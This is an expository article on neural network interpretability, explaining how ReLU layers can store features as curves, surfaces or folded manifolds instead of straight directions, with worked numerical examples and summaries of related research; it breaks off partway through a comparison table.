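# Features Encoded as Curves and Surfaces in ReLU Networks

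## What does it mean to store a feature as a direction, and what else could a network do?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers and then transforms that list many times. In those numbers, the network has to keep track of facts about the input, such as that a sentence is in French, that a picture contains a dog, or that the current line of text is 42 characters long. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, need to know how the network stores these facts. They usually assume that each fact has its own direction, so that more of the property moves the numbers further along one straight line. Networks can also lay out the values of a quantity along a curve or across a surface, and they can store a fact in an arrangement that no single direction reveals.

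### Layers, features and the tools for finding them

A ReLU layer takes a list of numbers x and computes ReLU(Wx + b). W is a table of weights with one row for each unit of the layer, b is a list of constants (the biases), and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. For example, a layer with two units might receive the input (3, 1). The first unit, with weights (2, −1) and bias −1, computes 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and outputs 4. The second, with weights (−1, 1) and bias 0, computes −3 + 1 = −2 and outputs 0. The layer's activation is (4, 0), a point in its activation space, which here is a plane with one axis per unit. In a large language model, a layer's activation space has thousands of axes.

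A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a country". A readout is any function that recovers the feature from the activations. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activations, with a threshold if the answer is yes or no. For example, the answer might be yes when 0.5 times the first unit plus 2 times the second is above 3. Researchers often fit a linear readout themselves, for example on ten thousand recorded activations labeled "French" or "English", and call it a linear probe.

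A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations and measure how the output changes. For example, if a model has to name the day two days after Monday, they can overwrite its internal representation of Monday with that of Friday and check whether the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If activations in a thousand dimensions vary mostly within one plane, the first two directions span that plane, and plotting the points along them shows the shape they form.

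Layers often store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two yes-or-no features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. The value of h is 1 when only f₁ is present, −1 when only f₂ is present and 0 when neither is. The features interfere when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0 again. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input in 10,000.

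A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo superposition. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For example, an activation on the words "Paris in December" might become 3 times a Paris direction plus 2 times a December direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than large language models. Word embeddings assign each word a list of numbers, and researchers found that the list for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, drew on such findings to state a linear representation hypothesis. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and an input in which several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on produces the activation

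x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "grass" has (0.6, 0.8). A picture with dog at strength 3 and grass at strength 1 is stored as (3.6, 0.8). A readout along the dog direction returns 3.6 rather than 3, because the two directions overlap. Networks can tolerate a lot of overlap when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks that stored five rare features in two dimensions, with the features' directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

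They expected features to be stored as directions because a layer mostly computes weighted sums. A unit that matches its input against a template of weights responds more strongly the better the match, so its output is already a strength along an axis. The next layer also begins with a weighted sum, so one of its units can detect a feature stored as a direction in a single step. They also argued that directions help a network generalise, because what it learns about one direction carries over to inputs far from those it has seen.

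The same paper has an appendix on how a network might do otherwise. To pack two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t, round x down to one of Z levels and let y fill the gap between levels:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, t is 0.362. The first decimal holds a coarse x and the remaining decimals hold y. A ReLU network can't make the sudden jumps in this function, but it can approximate them with steep ramps. Even with Z = 3 and fairly wide ramps, Elhage and colleagues found that this method had a smaller error than linear compression, such as keeping one of the two numbers or storing their average. They still doubted that large models do this pervasively. The network would have to unpack t before computing with it, and they estimated that this one pair of numbers would require about 36 neurons. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure,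 which improves the weights in small steps, also might not easily line up the packing with the unpacking. They called part of their case intuition, and they hadn't searched trained language models for such codes.

Later writers have found that the linear representation hypothesis covers several different claims. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* lists three usages: differences between word pairs are parallel, a linear probe predicts a concept, and adding a fixed vector to the activations changes one attribute of the output. There is no guarantee in advance that all three hold together. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) distinguishes between a feature as a displacement, as something a linear function can decode, and as one term in a sum. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, report that the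 field has no consensus on the correct formulation.

For curved codes, the most important distinction is between writing features into a layer and reading them out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the layer embeds features linearly in its activations, from linear accessibility, where a linear function can decode them. If at most k of m features are present at once, a layer whose width grows like k log(m/k) is enough for a nonlinear decoder. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the result, a single linear decoder that works for every combination needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². A layer can therefore store every feature as a direction even when the weighted sums in the next layer can't recover them all accurately.

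### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

Calling a representation nonlinear may mean that the network had to compute the feature as a nonlinear function of the input. This is nearly always true, but it doesn't determine the shape of the representation. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are switches that are each 0 or 1, no weighted sum of them gives the feature "exactly one is on". Two ReLU units can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. A further layer can then write the result along a straight line like any other feature. Elhage and colleagues state explicitly that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that in their hypothesis only the step from features to activations is linear.

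The word may also mean that the feature's values lie on a curve or surface in activation space, or that no linear readout recovers the feature. People often confuse these two claims, and three two-dimensional examples show how they differ.

In a direction code, the values of a feature lie on a line. Suppose a layer stores t, the number of characters so far, as the point t × (0.6, 0.8). Ten characters are stored at (6, 8) and twenty at (12, 16). Each further character moves the point by the same step, and the weighted sum 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ of the two activations equals t exactly.

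The layer could instead place t, which runs from 0 to 90, at (cos t, sin t), with t in degrees. The points then lie on a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Going from 0 to 45 moves the activation by (−0.29, 0.71), mostly up, while going from 45 to 90 moves it by (−0.71, 0.29), mostly left. No single direction corresponds to "more characters", so this is a manifold code, and the arc is the feature manifold. The arc's intrinsic dimension is one, because one number fixes a position on it, but its span, the smallest flat subspace that contains it, has two dimensions.

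Yet a linear readout works well on this curved code. The formula 45 + 43.1 × (a₂ − a₁) estimates t to within two characters. A linear threshold can also determine exactly whether t is above 60, or any other value, because a straight line through the origin can divide the arc at any point.

If the arc closes into a full circle, a linear readout recovers the sine and cosine of the angle exactly, because they are the two coordinates. It can only approximate the angle itself, which jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 at one point. For points spread evenly around the circle, the best weighted sum of the coordinates accounts for only 61% of the angle's variance.

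Suppose a pair of activations (a₁, a₂) lies within distance 1 of the point (5, 5) for inputs with some property, and on a ring of radius 3 around that point for inputs without it. Any straight line that puts the centre on the "yes" side also puts at least half the ring there, so every linear readout fails badly. The activations still fully determine the property, and a nonlinear readout can easily recover it. Four ReLU units can compute |a₁ − 5| + |a₂ − 5|, which stays below 1.5 in the cluster and is at least 3 on the ring.

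A linear readout can do badly even without curvature. The packed number t of Elhage and colleagues lies on a single straight axis. With Z = 3, and x and y spread evenly over their ranges, a linear function of t accounts for only a ninth of the variance of y, although a nonlinear function recovers y completely.

The original argument for directions is that the next layer starts with a weighted sum, which is a reason to expect codes that a weighted sum can decode. The arc is also such a code, so the argument gives little reason to expect a line rather than a gentle curve. It does count against the cluster in the ring and against packing schemes.

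### Linear as "adds and scales"

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argued that some features in language models need more than one dimension. An early version of their paper led Chris Olah, one of the authors of the 2022 paper, to revisit its wording in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. He concluded that the 2022 definition had conflated two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematician's sense. He kept the name "linear representation" for the mathematical claim, which has two parts:

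- Composition as addition: when two features are present together, the activation is the sum of what each would contribute alone.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature is present more strongly, its contribution gets longer and keeps its direction.

A curved feature can encode both a value and an intensity. Its contribution to the activation is s × γ(t), where t is the value (such as the day of the week), γ(t) is the corresponding point on the curve, and s is the intensity, or how strongly the feature is present. Changing s while holding t fixed moves the activation along a ray from zero, and changing t moves it to another ray. Together the rays form a surface that narrows to a point as s goes to zero. If the curve is a circle off to one side of the origin in three dimensions, the surface is a cone. Because intensity adds a dimension, a feature with one-dimensional values occupies a two-dimensional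 surface. When Engels and colleagues plotted the circle of weekdays in the language model GPT-2, the top principal component was intensity and the circle appeared only in the next two.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the same idea in a multidimensional version of the hypothesis. In this version, each feature present in the input has a non-negative scaling for its presence, and the feature can form a manifold within its own subspace.

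Under this definition the arc counts as linear. The packed number t doesn't, because doubling 0.362 gives 0.724, which unpacks to different values of x and y rather than to more of either. Olah thought this distinction was worth keeping because most interpretability methods need little change to handle features with several dimensions, whereas if addition and scaling failed, researchers would have to revisit basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights.

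His definition therefore allows curvature. He considered also requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but wasn't sure this belonged in the definition. The requirement is awkward for a manifold because the vectors to neighbouring points are nearly parallel. On the arc above, the points for 40 and 45 characters have a cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 would mean the same direction), so a readout tuned to one responds almost as strongly to the other.

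Scaling is also a problem for features that store quantities, because it changes the value instead of making the feature stronger. Prieto and colleagues note that if a direction stores the cosine of an angle, scaling the activation gives a different cosine or an impossible value above 1. Likewise, in the straight-line character count, doubling the activation for 21 characters gives 42 characters. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding and contrast them with presence-coding features such as "this token is the word cat", where a detector only has to tell whether the feature is present.

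### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues approached the matter through statistics. They define a feature as a function that takes some subset of inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions. Any two-dimensional feature might be two one-dimensional features that a researcher has lumped together, so they ask whether some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b in either of two ways:

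- The parts are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The distribution is a mixture of pieces that never occur together, at least one of them lower-dimensional. Their example is dog breeds, where each breed has its own axis and only one is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either split. A circle is irreducible for two reasons. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible vertical ones, so the coordinates are far from independent however the axes are rotated, and no straight line contains a sizeable share of the points.

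Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so two scores replace them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so a high value is evidence against independence. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin flat band, so a low value is evidence against a mixture. The weekday circle had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, making it more irreducible on both measures than typical clusters of SAE directions in the same model.

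Irreducibility comes closest to the claim that values lie on a curve or surface, but the two differ. Points spread evenly over a flat, filled disc are also irreducible, because a horizontal coordinate near the edge restricts the vertical one to a narrow range. The definition doesn't consider readability. In explaining its title, the paper says that its features are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. The paper also lists as a limitation that the definition is purely statistical. A shape can pass the test without the network ever using it as a unit, so the paper includes interventions as well.

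### Linear and non-linear superposition

The definitions of Prieto and colleagues concern reading. They take d features with values f₁ to f_d, write each one along a direction in a layer with fewer than d dimensions, and ask how well a decoder recovers feature i. The score is

R²ᵢ = 1 − (mean squared error on fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. A set of features is in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with another's and some decoder reaches at least 1 − ε on all of them, for a chosen tolerance ε. A feature in such a set is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach that score for it, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

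Every feature in this scheme has a straight direction, but a weighted sum isn't always enough to undo the interference. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two features share one number, h, the best linear decoder reaches R² = 1/2 however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder, which estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), reaches about 0.99 when each feature appears in 1% of inputs. At any reasonably strict tolerance, these features are in non-linear superposition, and a low score for a linear decoder doesn't mean they are absent.

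One network can contain both linear and non-linear superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on records of which of 10,000 common words appear in Wikipedia passages. With 800 dimensions available and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition.

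Non-linear superposition is a much milder condition than the cluster inside the ring, because its linear decoder has to return a feature's value as a weighted sum with no threshold afterwards. If a threshold is allowed, "h is above 0.5" detects f₁ in every case except when f₂ is also present. No threshold helps with the cluster in the ring. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) names the two standards separately. A feature has a weak linear representation if a flat cut separates the inputs that have it from those that don't, and an ε-linear representation if a weighted sum plus a constant returns its value with small error on every input. The stricter standard matters for computation because later layers can combine features that meet it. This isn't guaranteed for features that are only separated by a flat cut.

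## How does a ReLU layer turn a single quantity into a bent curve?

Suppose a layer's input varies only in one quantity, x. Unit i then computes ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ). Its output is zero on one side of the threshold x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and grows linearly with distance from the threshold on the other. As x increases past the threshold, a unit with a positive weight switches on and a unit with a negative weight switches off.

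Between two neighbouring thresholds, the same units stay on and their outputs change at constant rates, so the layer's activation h(x) moves through activation space in a straight line. At a threshold, one output starts or stops changing, and the path changes direction. The whole path is a piecewise linear curve.

### Three units and a peak

Three units with weight 1 and biases 0, −1 and −2 produce

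h(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2))

| x | h(x) | h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 0 |

From x = 0 to x = 1 only h₁ changes, so the path runs along (1, 0, 0). At x = 1 it turns 45 degrees to run along (1, 1, 0), and at x = 2 it turns another 35 degrees to run along (1, 1, 1). The curve is intrinsically one-dimensional, but it spans three dimensions.

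The last column of the table is a linear readout of h. It rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there, because beyond x = 2 the three terms have slopes of 1, −2 and 1, which cancel. A threshold of 0.5 on this readout separates values of x near 1 (between 0.5 and 1.5) from all others. No linear readout of x itself can do this. ax + c either rises everywhere, falls everywhere or stays constant, so a threshold on it can only separate large values from small ones.

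The cancellation depends on accurate weights. If the middle weight were −1.98 instead of −2, the readout would be a harmless 0.04 at x = 3, but at x = 100 it would be 1.98, which is higher than the peak.

A unit in the next layer can apply the same weights and the threshold together by computing ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ − 0.5). A unit's tuning curve is its response plotted against the value of a quantity. The tuning curves in the first layer are ramps, while this unit's is a bump that is zero outside the range from 0.5 to 1.5. With more ramps, at thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, the next layer can build a bump around every threshold except the first and last. Neighbouring bumps share some of the same ramps.

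Each further layer can also add bends. A function of x with n bends has n + 1 straight pieces, and another ReLU can add at most one bend to each piece, where that piece crosses zero. The result has at most 2n + 1 bends, as *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models* (2022) shows.

### What a linear readout of the curve can compute

Any linear readout of a one-input ReLU layer has the form

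f(x) = c + v₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + …

In *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020) rewrote this formula in terms of the bends in f. Unit i puts a bend at −bᵢ/wᵢ, where the slope of f increases by |wᵢ|vᵢ. The layer's weights and biases fix where f can bend, and the readout weights then determine how much. Linear readouts of h give the piecewise linear functions whose bends lie at the units' thresholds. Mathematicians call such functions linear splines and their bends knots. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (2024) notes that shifted copies of ReLU are a standard set of building blocks for linear splines. *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks* (2024) matches each hidden unit to one knot, whose position depends on training.

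The general result needs a qualification because, as Sahs and colleagues note, the usual formula for a spline includes a free straight-line term and a ReLU layer has none. If every unit has a positive weight, every readout is flat to the left of the lowest threshold. A unit that stays on over the whole range of x, as h₁ does for positive x, supplies the straight-line term. Two units that face opposite ways from the same threshold also supply it, since ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) = x − 1. So does a skip connection, which carries x around the layer and adds it to the output.

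If every threshold lies outside the range of x, the path is straight and the layer holds a direction code. If every bias is zero, all the thresholds are at x = 0 and the path has a single corner. When the weights and biases start as Gaussian random numbers with the same spread, half of the thresholds lie between −1 and 1 and only about 6% are more than 10 from zero, according to the distribution that Sahs and colleagues derived. They found that such networks had trouble fitting functions with a lot of curvature far from zero, and that training moved the thresholds towards the regions where the target function curves.

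### Angles and closed curves

A layer can receive an angle θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A unit with weights (cos φ, sin φ) and no bias computes ReLU(cos(θ − φ)). It responds most strongly at its preferred angle φ and outputs zero on the opposite half of the circle. Curve detectors in image classifiers also have preferred orientations.

With eight units whose preferred angles are 45 degrees apart, three or four units are on at any time. As θ goes once around the circle, the activation returns to its starting point, so the path is a closed curve. It has corners where units switch on or off, and the pieces between them are arcs because the input moves along a circle. The curve spans six of the eight dimensions.

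A threshold on a weighted sum of the original two coordinates can pick out any single arc of the circle, such as the angles within about 26 degrees of 45, but not two opposite arcs. A network that recognises the orientation of a line needs both arcs, because a line that points to 45 degrees also points to 225. In the ReLU code, the units that peak at 45 and 225 degrees sum to |cos(θ − 45°)|, so a threshold of 0.9 on that sum picks out both arcs.

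The curve can't be centred on the origin, because ReLU outputs are never negative. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), a theory of the brain's grid cells, describes a code for a cyclic quantity as a constant vector plus loops of different frequencies. A unit that varies only as ½cos θ needs a constant of ½ to avoid going negative. ReLU(cos θ) also contains ½cos θ, but its higher frequencies help raise its minimum to zero, so its constant is only 1/π, or about 0.32. Extra frequencies help in the grid-cell theory for the same reason, since a smaller constant leaves more activity to separate one value from another.

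### Folding a surface

If two quantities x and y vary, h traces a surface. Each unit has a boundary line in the (x, y) plane, where w₁x + w₂y + b = 0. The surface is flat between these lines and creased along them. Three lines that cross pairwise at different points divide the surface into seven flat pieces.

Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, argue that feed-forward networks make classes linearly separable mainly by folding the data. Weighted sums alone can't do this. They keep straight lines straight, so if no flat cut separates two classes beforehand, none does afterwards. The ReLU step folds the data, and the weights position the data so that the creases fall where they help separate the classes.

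In the simplest example, points on a number line between −1 and 1 belong to one class and all other points belong to a second. The units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) fold the line at zero into a right angle, with the positive values along one axis and the negative values along the other. The inner class is then at the corner, and the straight line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates it from the outer class. For a disc surrounded by another class, Keup and Helias trained a layer of three units, which folds the plane into a corner in three-dimensional space. A flat cut through that space correctly classified every point in the disc and 96.8% of the points around it. They estimate that N + 1 units are enough for an approximate solution in N dimensions.

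Folding requires a layer wider than the data. Otherwise, a crease flattens everything on its negative side, and points that were apart end up in the same place. Keup and Helias found one way to separate the disc from the surrounding class with layers only two units wide. It took seven layers, each of which cut off part of that class and moved it aside.

To look for folding in a less artificial task, they trained networks to classify poker hands from ten numbers, the suit and rank of each of five cards. A linear classifier does little better than chance on this task. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units classified its training data perfectly, except for three of the ten types of hand. The activations varied in many more dimensions after each ReLU step than before it, as folding into spare dimensions should produce.

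The theory also predicts that an inner class should lie near a useful crease, where a unit's pre-activation (the weighted sum before ReLU) is close to zero, while outer classes should lie on both sides, with strongly positive and strongly negative values. Many trained units showed this two-humped pattern for some type of hand. Switching off ten of them reduced accuracy far more than switching off ten other units. Card values come in steps, which can produce several humps without folding, but an untrained network given the same cards had nearly single-humped distributions. The theory also links folding to the angle at which a unit's boundary cuts through the data, but this angle didn't distinguish the two-humped units from the rest.

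Random folds can be enough for simple shapes. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Nonlinear Networks Create Linearly Separable Features for Low-Dimensional Data*, consider flat subspaces that cross at the origin, such as the lines through (1, 1) and (−1, 1) in a plane. If ReLU acts directly on the two coordinates, half of the first line collapses to the origin and the other half stays on the diagonal. The second line maps to the two positive axes, on either side of that diagonal, so no straight line can separate the two. Mixing the coordinates before applying ReLU makes the lines separable. With the four units ReLU(x + y), ReLU(−x − y), ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), a linear readout can compute |x + y| − |x − y|, which is positive on the first line and negative on the second, except at the origin.

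Xu and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights separates two such subspaces with high probability if its units square their input instead of applying ReLU. The required width grows polynomially with the dimension of the subspaces, not with the number of input coordinates. In their experiments, ReLU layers needed similar widths.

The creases can run in any direction, and the direction determines what a linear readout can compute. If each unit responds to only one of the two quantities, x or y, every readout is a function of x plus a function of y. Such a sum can recognise a disc, because x² + y² has this form, but it can't determine whether exactly one of two switches is on. That task requires units that respond to a mixture of x and y.

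Some tasks don't need units that respond to a mixture of factors. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) argues that combining non-negative activity with an energy penalty pushes each unit to respond to a single factor. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) reports an example with a "what" task and a "where" task. Networks with ReLU units and a penalty on weights and activity developed a separate population of units for each task, while in networks without these constraints each unit responded to both inputs. The comparison changes both constraints at once, so it doesn't show what ReLU does without the penalty.

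### Reading distance from a centre

Folding also lets a ReLU layer decode the cluster inside a ring by measuring how far an activation lies from the cluster's centre.

Let r be the distance and θ the direction from the centre to the activation. Suppose the weight vectors of K units point in evenly spaced directions φ₁ to φ_K, and the biases make every pre-activation zero at the centre. Unit k then outputs r × ReLU(cos(θ − φ_k)). ReLU(cos θ) averages 1/π over a full turn, so the K outputs sum to about Kr/π.

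For K = 8 this is 2.55r. The exact sum depends slightly on the direction:

- If the activation lies straight ahead of one unit, that unit contributes r and its two neighbours contribute 0.71r each, which makes 2.41r.
- If it lies midway between two units, they contribute 0.92r each and the next two contribute 0.38r each, which makes 2.61r.

The sum always stays between these values, and the points where it equals a given number form a regular octagon around the centre. With the cluster within distance 1 of the centre and the ring at radius 3, as before, the sum is at most 2.61 on the cluster and at least 7.24 on the ring. A threshold of 5 separates them with a margin of more than 2 on each side.

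Four units give a cruder measure, which varies between r and 1.41r and has square contours. Oddly, seven units are better than eight. The seven units switch on and off at fourteen different angles, so the contours have fourteen corners and the sum varies by only about 2.5%. Eight units give contours with only eight corners, because each unit switches on where the opposite one switches off.

Adding the outputs discards the direction θ, but other readouts of the same layer can recover it because the individual outputs still contain it. The readout matters in practice because at least one trained classifier stores the property "country" as a distance.

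### What ReLU destroys

A ReLU unit outputs zero whether its pre-activation is −0.1 or −100, so the layer discards any information carried only in the sizes of negative pre-activations. In the three-unit example, x = −1 and x = −50 both produce (0, 0, 0), so any later layer that receives only h computes the same output for both. A fourth unit, ReLU(−x), would preserve the difference.

This loss can change which points are close together even if the weights preserve every distance. For example, among the points (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−3, 0), the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) before ReLU is (1, 0). After ReLU, it is the point that started at (−3, 0), because ReLU moves that point to (0, 0). *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (2025) proves more generally that a distance-preserving matrix followed by ReLU can change the order of the distances among any three points.

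Losing information can help a classifier. Keup and Helias show that flattening part of the data can straighten a corner in the boundary between two classes. Repeated flattening can straighten a boundary shaped like a half-circle, but not a full circle.

### Shapes that a ReLU layer can't make

A ReLU layer's activations are never negative, so the dot product of two activation vectors is never negative. Two points on the layer's curve can therefore be at most 90 degrees apart as seen from the origin. This means that opposite values of a feature can't be at opposite points v and −v, although they can in a layer without ReLU.

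Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found a less obvious restriction. Let M(x, y) be the dot product of h(x) and h(y), a common measure of how similarly a layer represents two inputs. For a single ReLU layer with the inputs −1, 0 and 1,

M(−1, 1) ≤ ½[M(−1, 0) + M(0, 1)]

We can prove the inequality one unit at a time, writing p, q and s for the unit's outputs at −1, 0 and 1. If p and s are both positive, the unit is on at all three inputs, so q is the average of p and s. The unit then adds ps to the left-hand side and q² to the right, and q² is at least ps. If p or s is zero, the unit adds zero to the left and q², which can't be negative, to the right. Summing over the units gives the inequality.

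A single ReLU layer therefore can't map −1 and 1 to the same point, at distance 1 from the origin, while mapping 0 to the origin. Two layers can do this if the first has the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which fold the number line into a right angle, and a unit in the second adds their outputs. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, that unit outputs 1, 0 and 1.

Adding units doesn't remove the restriction. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) shows that a wide enough ReLU layer can reproduce any weighted average of two other ReLU layers' similarities by scaling their units and stacking them together. But if every unit satisfies an inequality, the weighted average must satisfy it too.

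The inequality arises because 0 is the midpoint of −1 and 1. Theiss and colleagues prove that if the inputs are instead the corners of a triangle, a wide enough layer can match any pattern of relative similarities among them as closely as desired. The same holds for larger sets in which no input is a weighted average of the others, even if some weights are negative. Small sets of images with many pixels typically meet this condition. The inequality therefore matters mainly when a quantity reaches the layer along a straight line, and much less once earlier layers have bent that line into a curve.

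Within these limits, the function a network computes doesn't determine the shape of its curve. For example, a unit whose readout weight is zero changes h without affecting the output. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks to detect when exactly one of two switches is on and obtained two families of solutions with almost unrelated similarities. By adding and rescaling units, they could give a network from one family nearly the geometry of the other while keeping its output exactly the same. So h can contain a bend that the network doesn't use. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, the geometry is unique in many cases, including these small networks.

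### ReLU and tanh networks learn different geometries

Another common activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes of two clusters each. Some networks used ReLU and others used tanh.

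Both kinds of network learned the task. In the tanh networks, the hidden layer came to reflect mostly the two classes, while in the ReLU networks it kept more of the arrangement of the four clusters. Alleman and colleagues measured this by testing whether a linear readout could recover other ways of dividing the clusters into pairs, which the networks had never learned. During training, these readouts became more accurate in ReLU networks and less accurate in tanh networks.

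The difference arises because gradient descent scales each input's effect on a unit's weights by the slope of the activation function at that input. A ReLU unit has slope 1 where it is on and 0 where it is off, so it learns only from inputs that already activate it. If a unit starts out slightly more responsive to one cluster, training tends to strengthen that response. The slope of tanh is small at both extremes, so a unit that already responds strongly to one cluster learns little more from it, and its response to the other cluster in the class catches up.

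To check this explanation, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1 so that it leveled off on both sides. The networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, even though the function still had a corner at zero. Shifting the corner so that ReLU was linear around zero had only a modest effect.

The contrast depends on the task. It disappeared when the two classes occupied opposite corners of a square, a task for which one layer can't produce the simple class geometry with any activation function. Networks with five and ten hidden layers still showed the contrast, as did image classifiers, including the standard ResNet-18, though its size varied.

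These experiments used separate clusters, not a continuous quantity. By extrapolation, if the same mechanism operates along a number line, different units should specialise in different stretches of the line, which would bend the curve in many places.

### How much carries over to language models

Many language models use smooth variants of ReLU, such as GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for very positive ones, with a gentle bend in between. With GELU, the chain of straight segments becomes a smooth curve, and the readout still has a peak, though a lower and wider one. In the three-unit example, h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ becomes 0.68 at x = 1, 0.27 at x = 0 and x = 2, and −0.07 at x = 3. Keup and Helias also expect smooth units to help with separation, because a bend, like a crease, lets a flat cut reach the inside of a class.

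ReLU outputs are never negative, but GELU dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs, so the inequality for −1, 0 and 1 isn't guaranteed. Many recent models also use gated units, which multiply the activation function's output by a second weighted sum and can produce large negative outputs. The comparison with tanh probably does apply to GELU, because the capped-ReLU experiment suggests that the difference depends on whether the function levels off on one side or both, and GELU levels off on one.

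Researchers also often look for curves in a language model's residual stream, a running total that layers read from and add to. A ReLU layer multiplies h by another table of weights before adding the result to the stream, so each coordinate of what it adds is a linear readout of h. If x reaches the layer along a straight line, each of these coordinates is a piecewise linear function of x with bends at the layer's thresholds, and the layer's contribution is again a chain of straight segments. These coordinates can be negative, so the stream isn't subject to the restrictions on h and can hold opposite values at opposite points. Information that ReLU destroys inside a layer may also survive, because the stream carries the original value past it.

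Curves in the residual stream can also come from operations other than ReLU-like units. Most language models rescale the stream's activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. If x is stored along a straight line that misses the origin, this rescaling alone bends the line into an arc. Attention, which copies information between positions in the text, is also nonlinear and can bend a quantity in other ways.

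## Why would training favour a curve over a straight line?

Although a ReLU layer can also leave a quantity on a straight line, training may favour a curve because it keeps more values apart in a limited space or because later layers can do more with it. A curve can also arise simply because features in the training data are correlated in a circular pattern.

### Keeping 150 values apart

Suppose a language model has to track how many characters the current line of text contains, from 1 to 150. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied this count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked why the model doesn't represent it along a straight line. To predict whether the next word fits, the model has to distinguish 41 characters from 42, and 141 from 142. Activations are noisy, so the points for neighbouring counts need to be at least some distance δ apart.

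If neighbouring counts are δ apart on a line that starts at the origin, the vector for count t has length tδ, so the vector for 150 characters is 150 times as long as the vector for one. That vector would dominate everything else in the activation. If the model keeps the vectors short instead, neighbouring counts are too close together.

Normalisation, the rescaling of activations before each layer, makes this worse. It moves all the points on a line that starts at the origin to the same place, and it bends any other line into an arc of less than 180 degrees, however long the line is. Suppose a line passes the origin at a distance of 10, with zero characters at the nearest point and each further character one unit along. After rescaling, the step from 0 to 1 covers 5.7 degrees, while the step from 148 to 149 covers only 0.03 degrees.

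At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own dimension. All the counts would be far apart, but this would take up 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues add that it wouldn't be robust to errors in the model's estimate. If the true count is 42 and the model estimates 43, the activation is as far from the correct one as if it had estimated 140. On a curve, a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the activation.

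A curve in a few dimensions lies between these extremes. The table compares four ways to store 150 values with vectors no longer than 1:

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
| Line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
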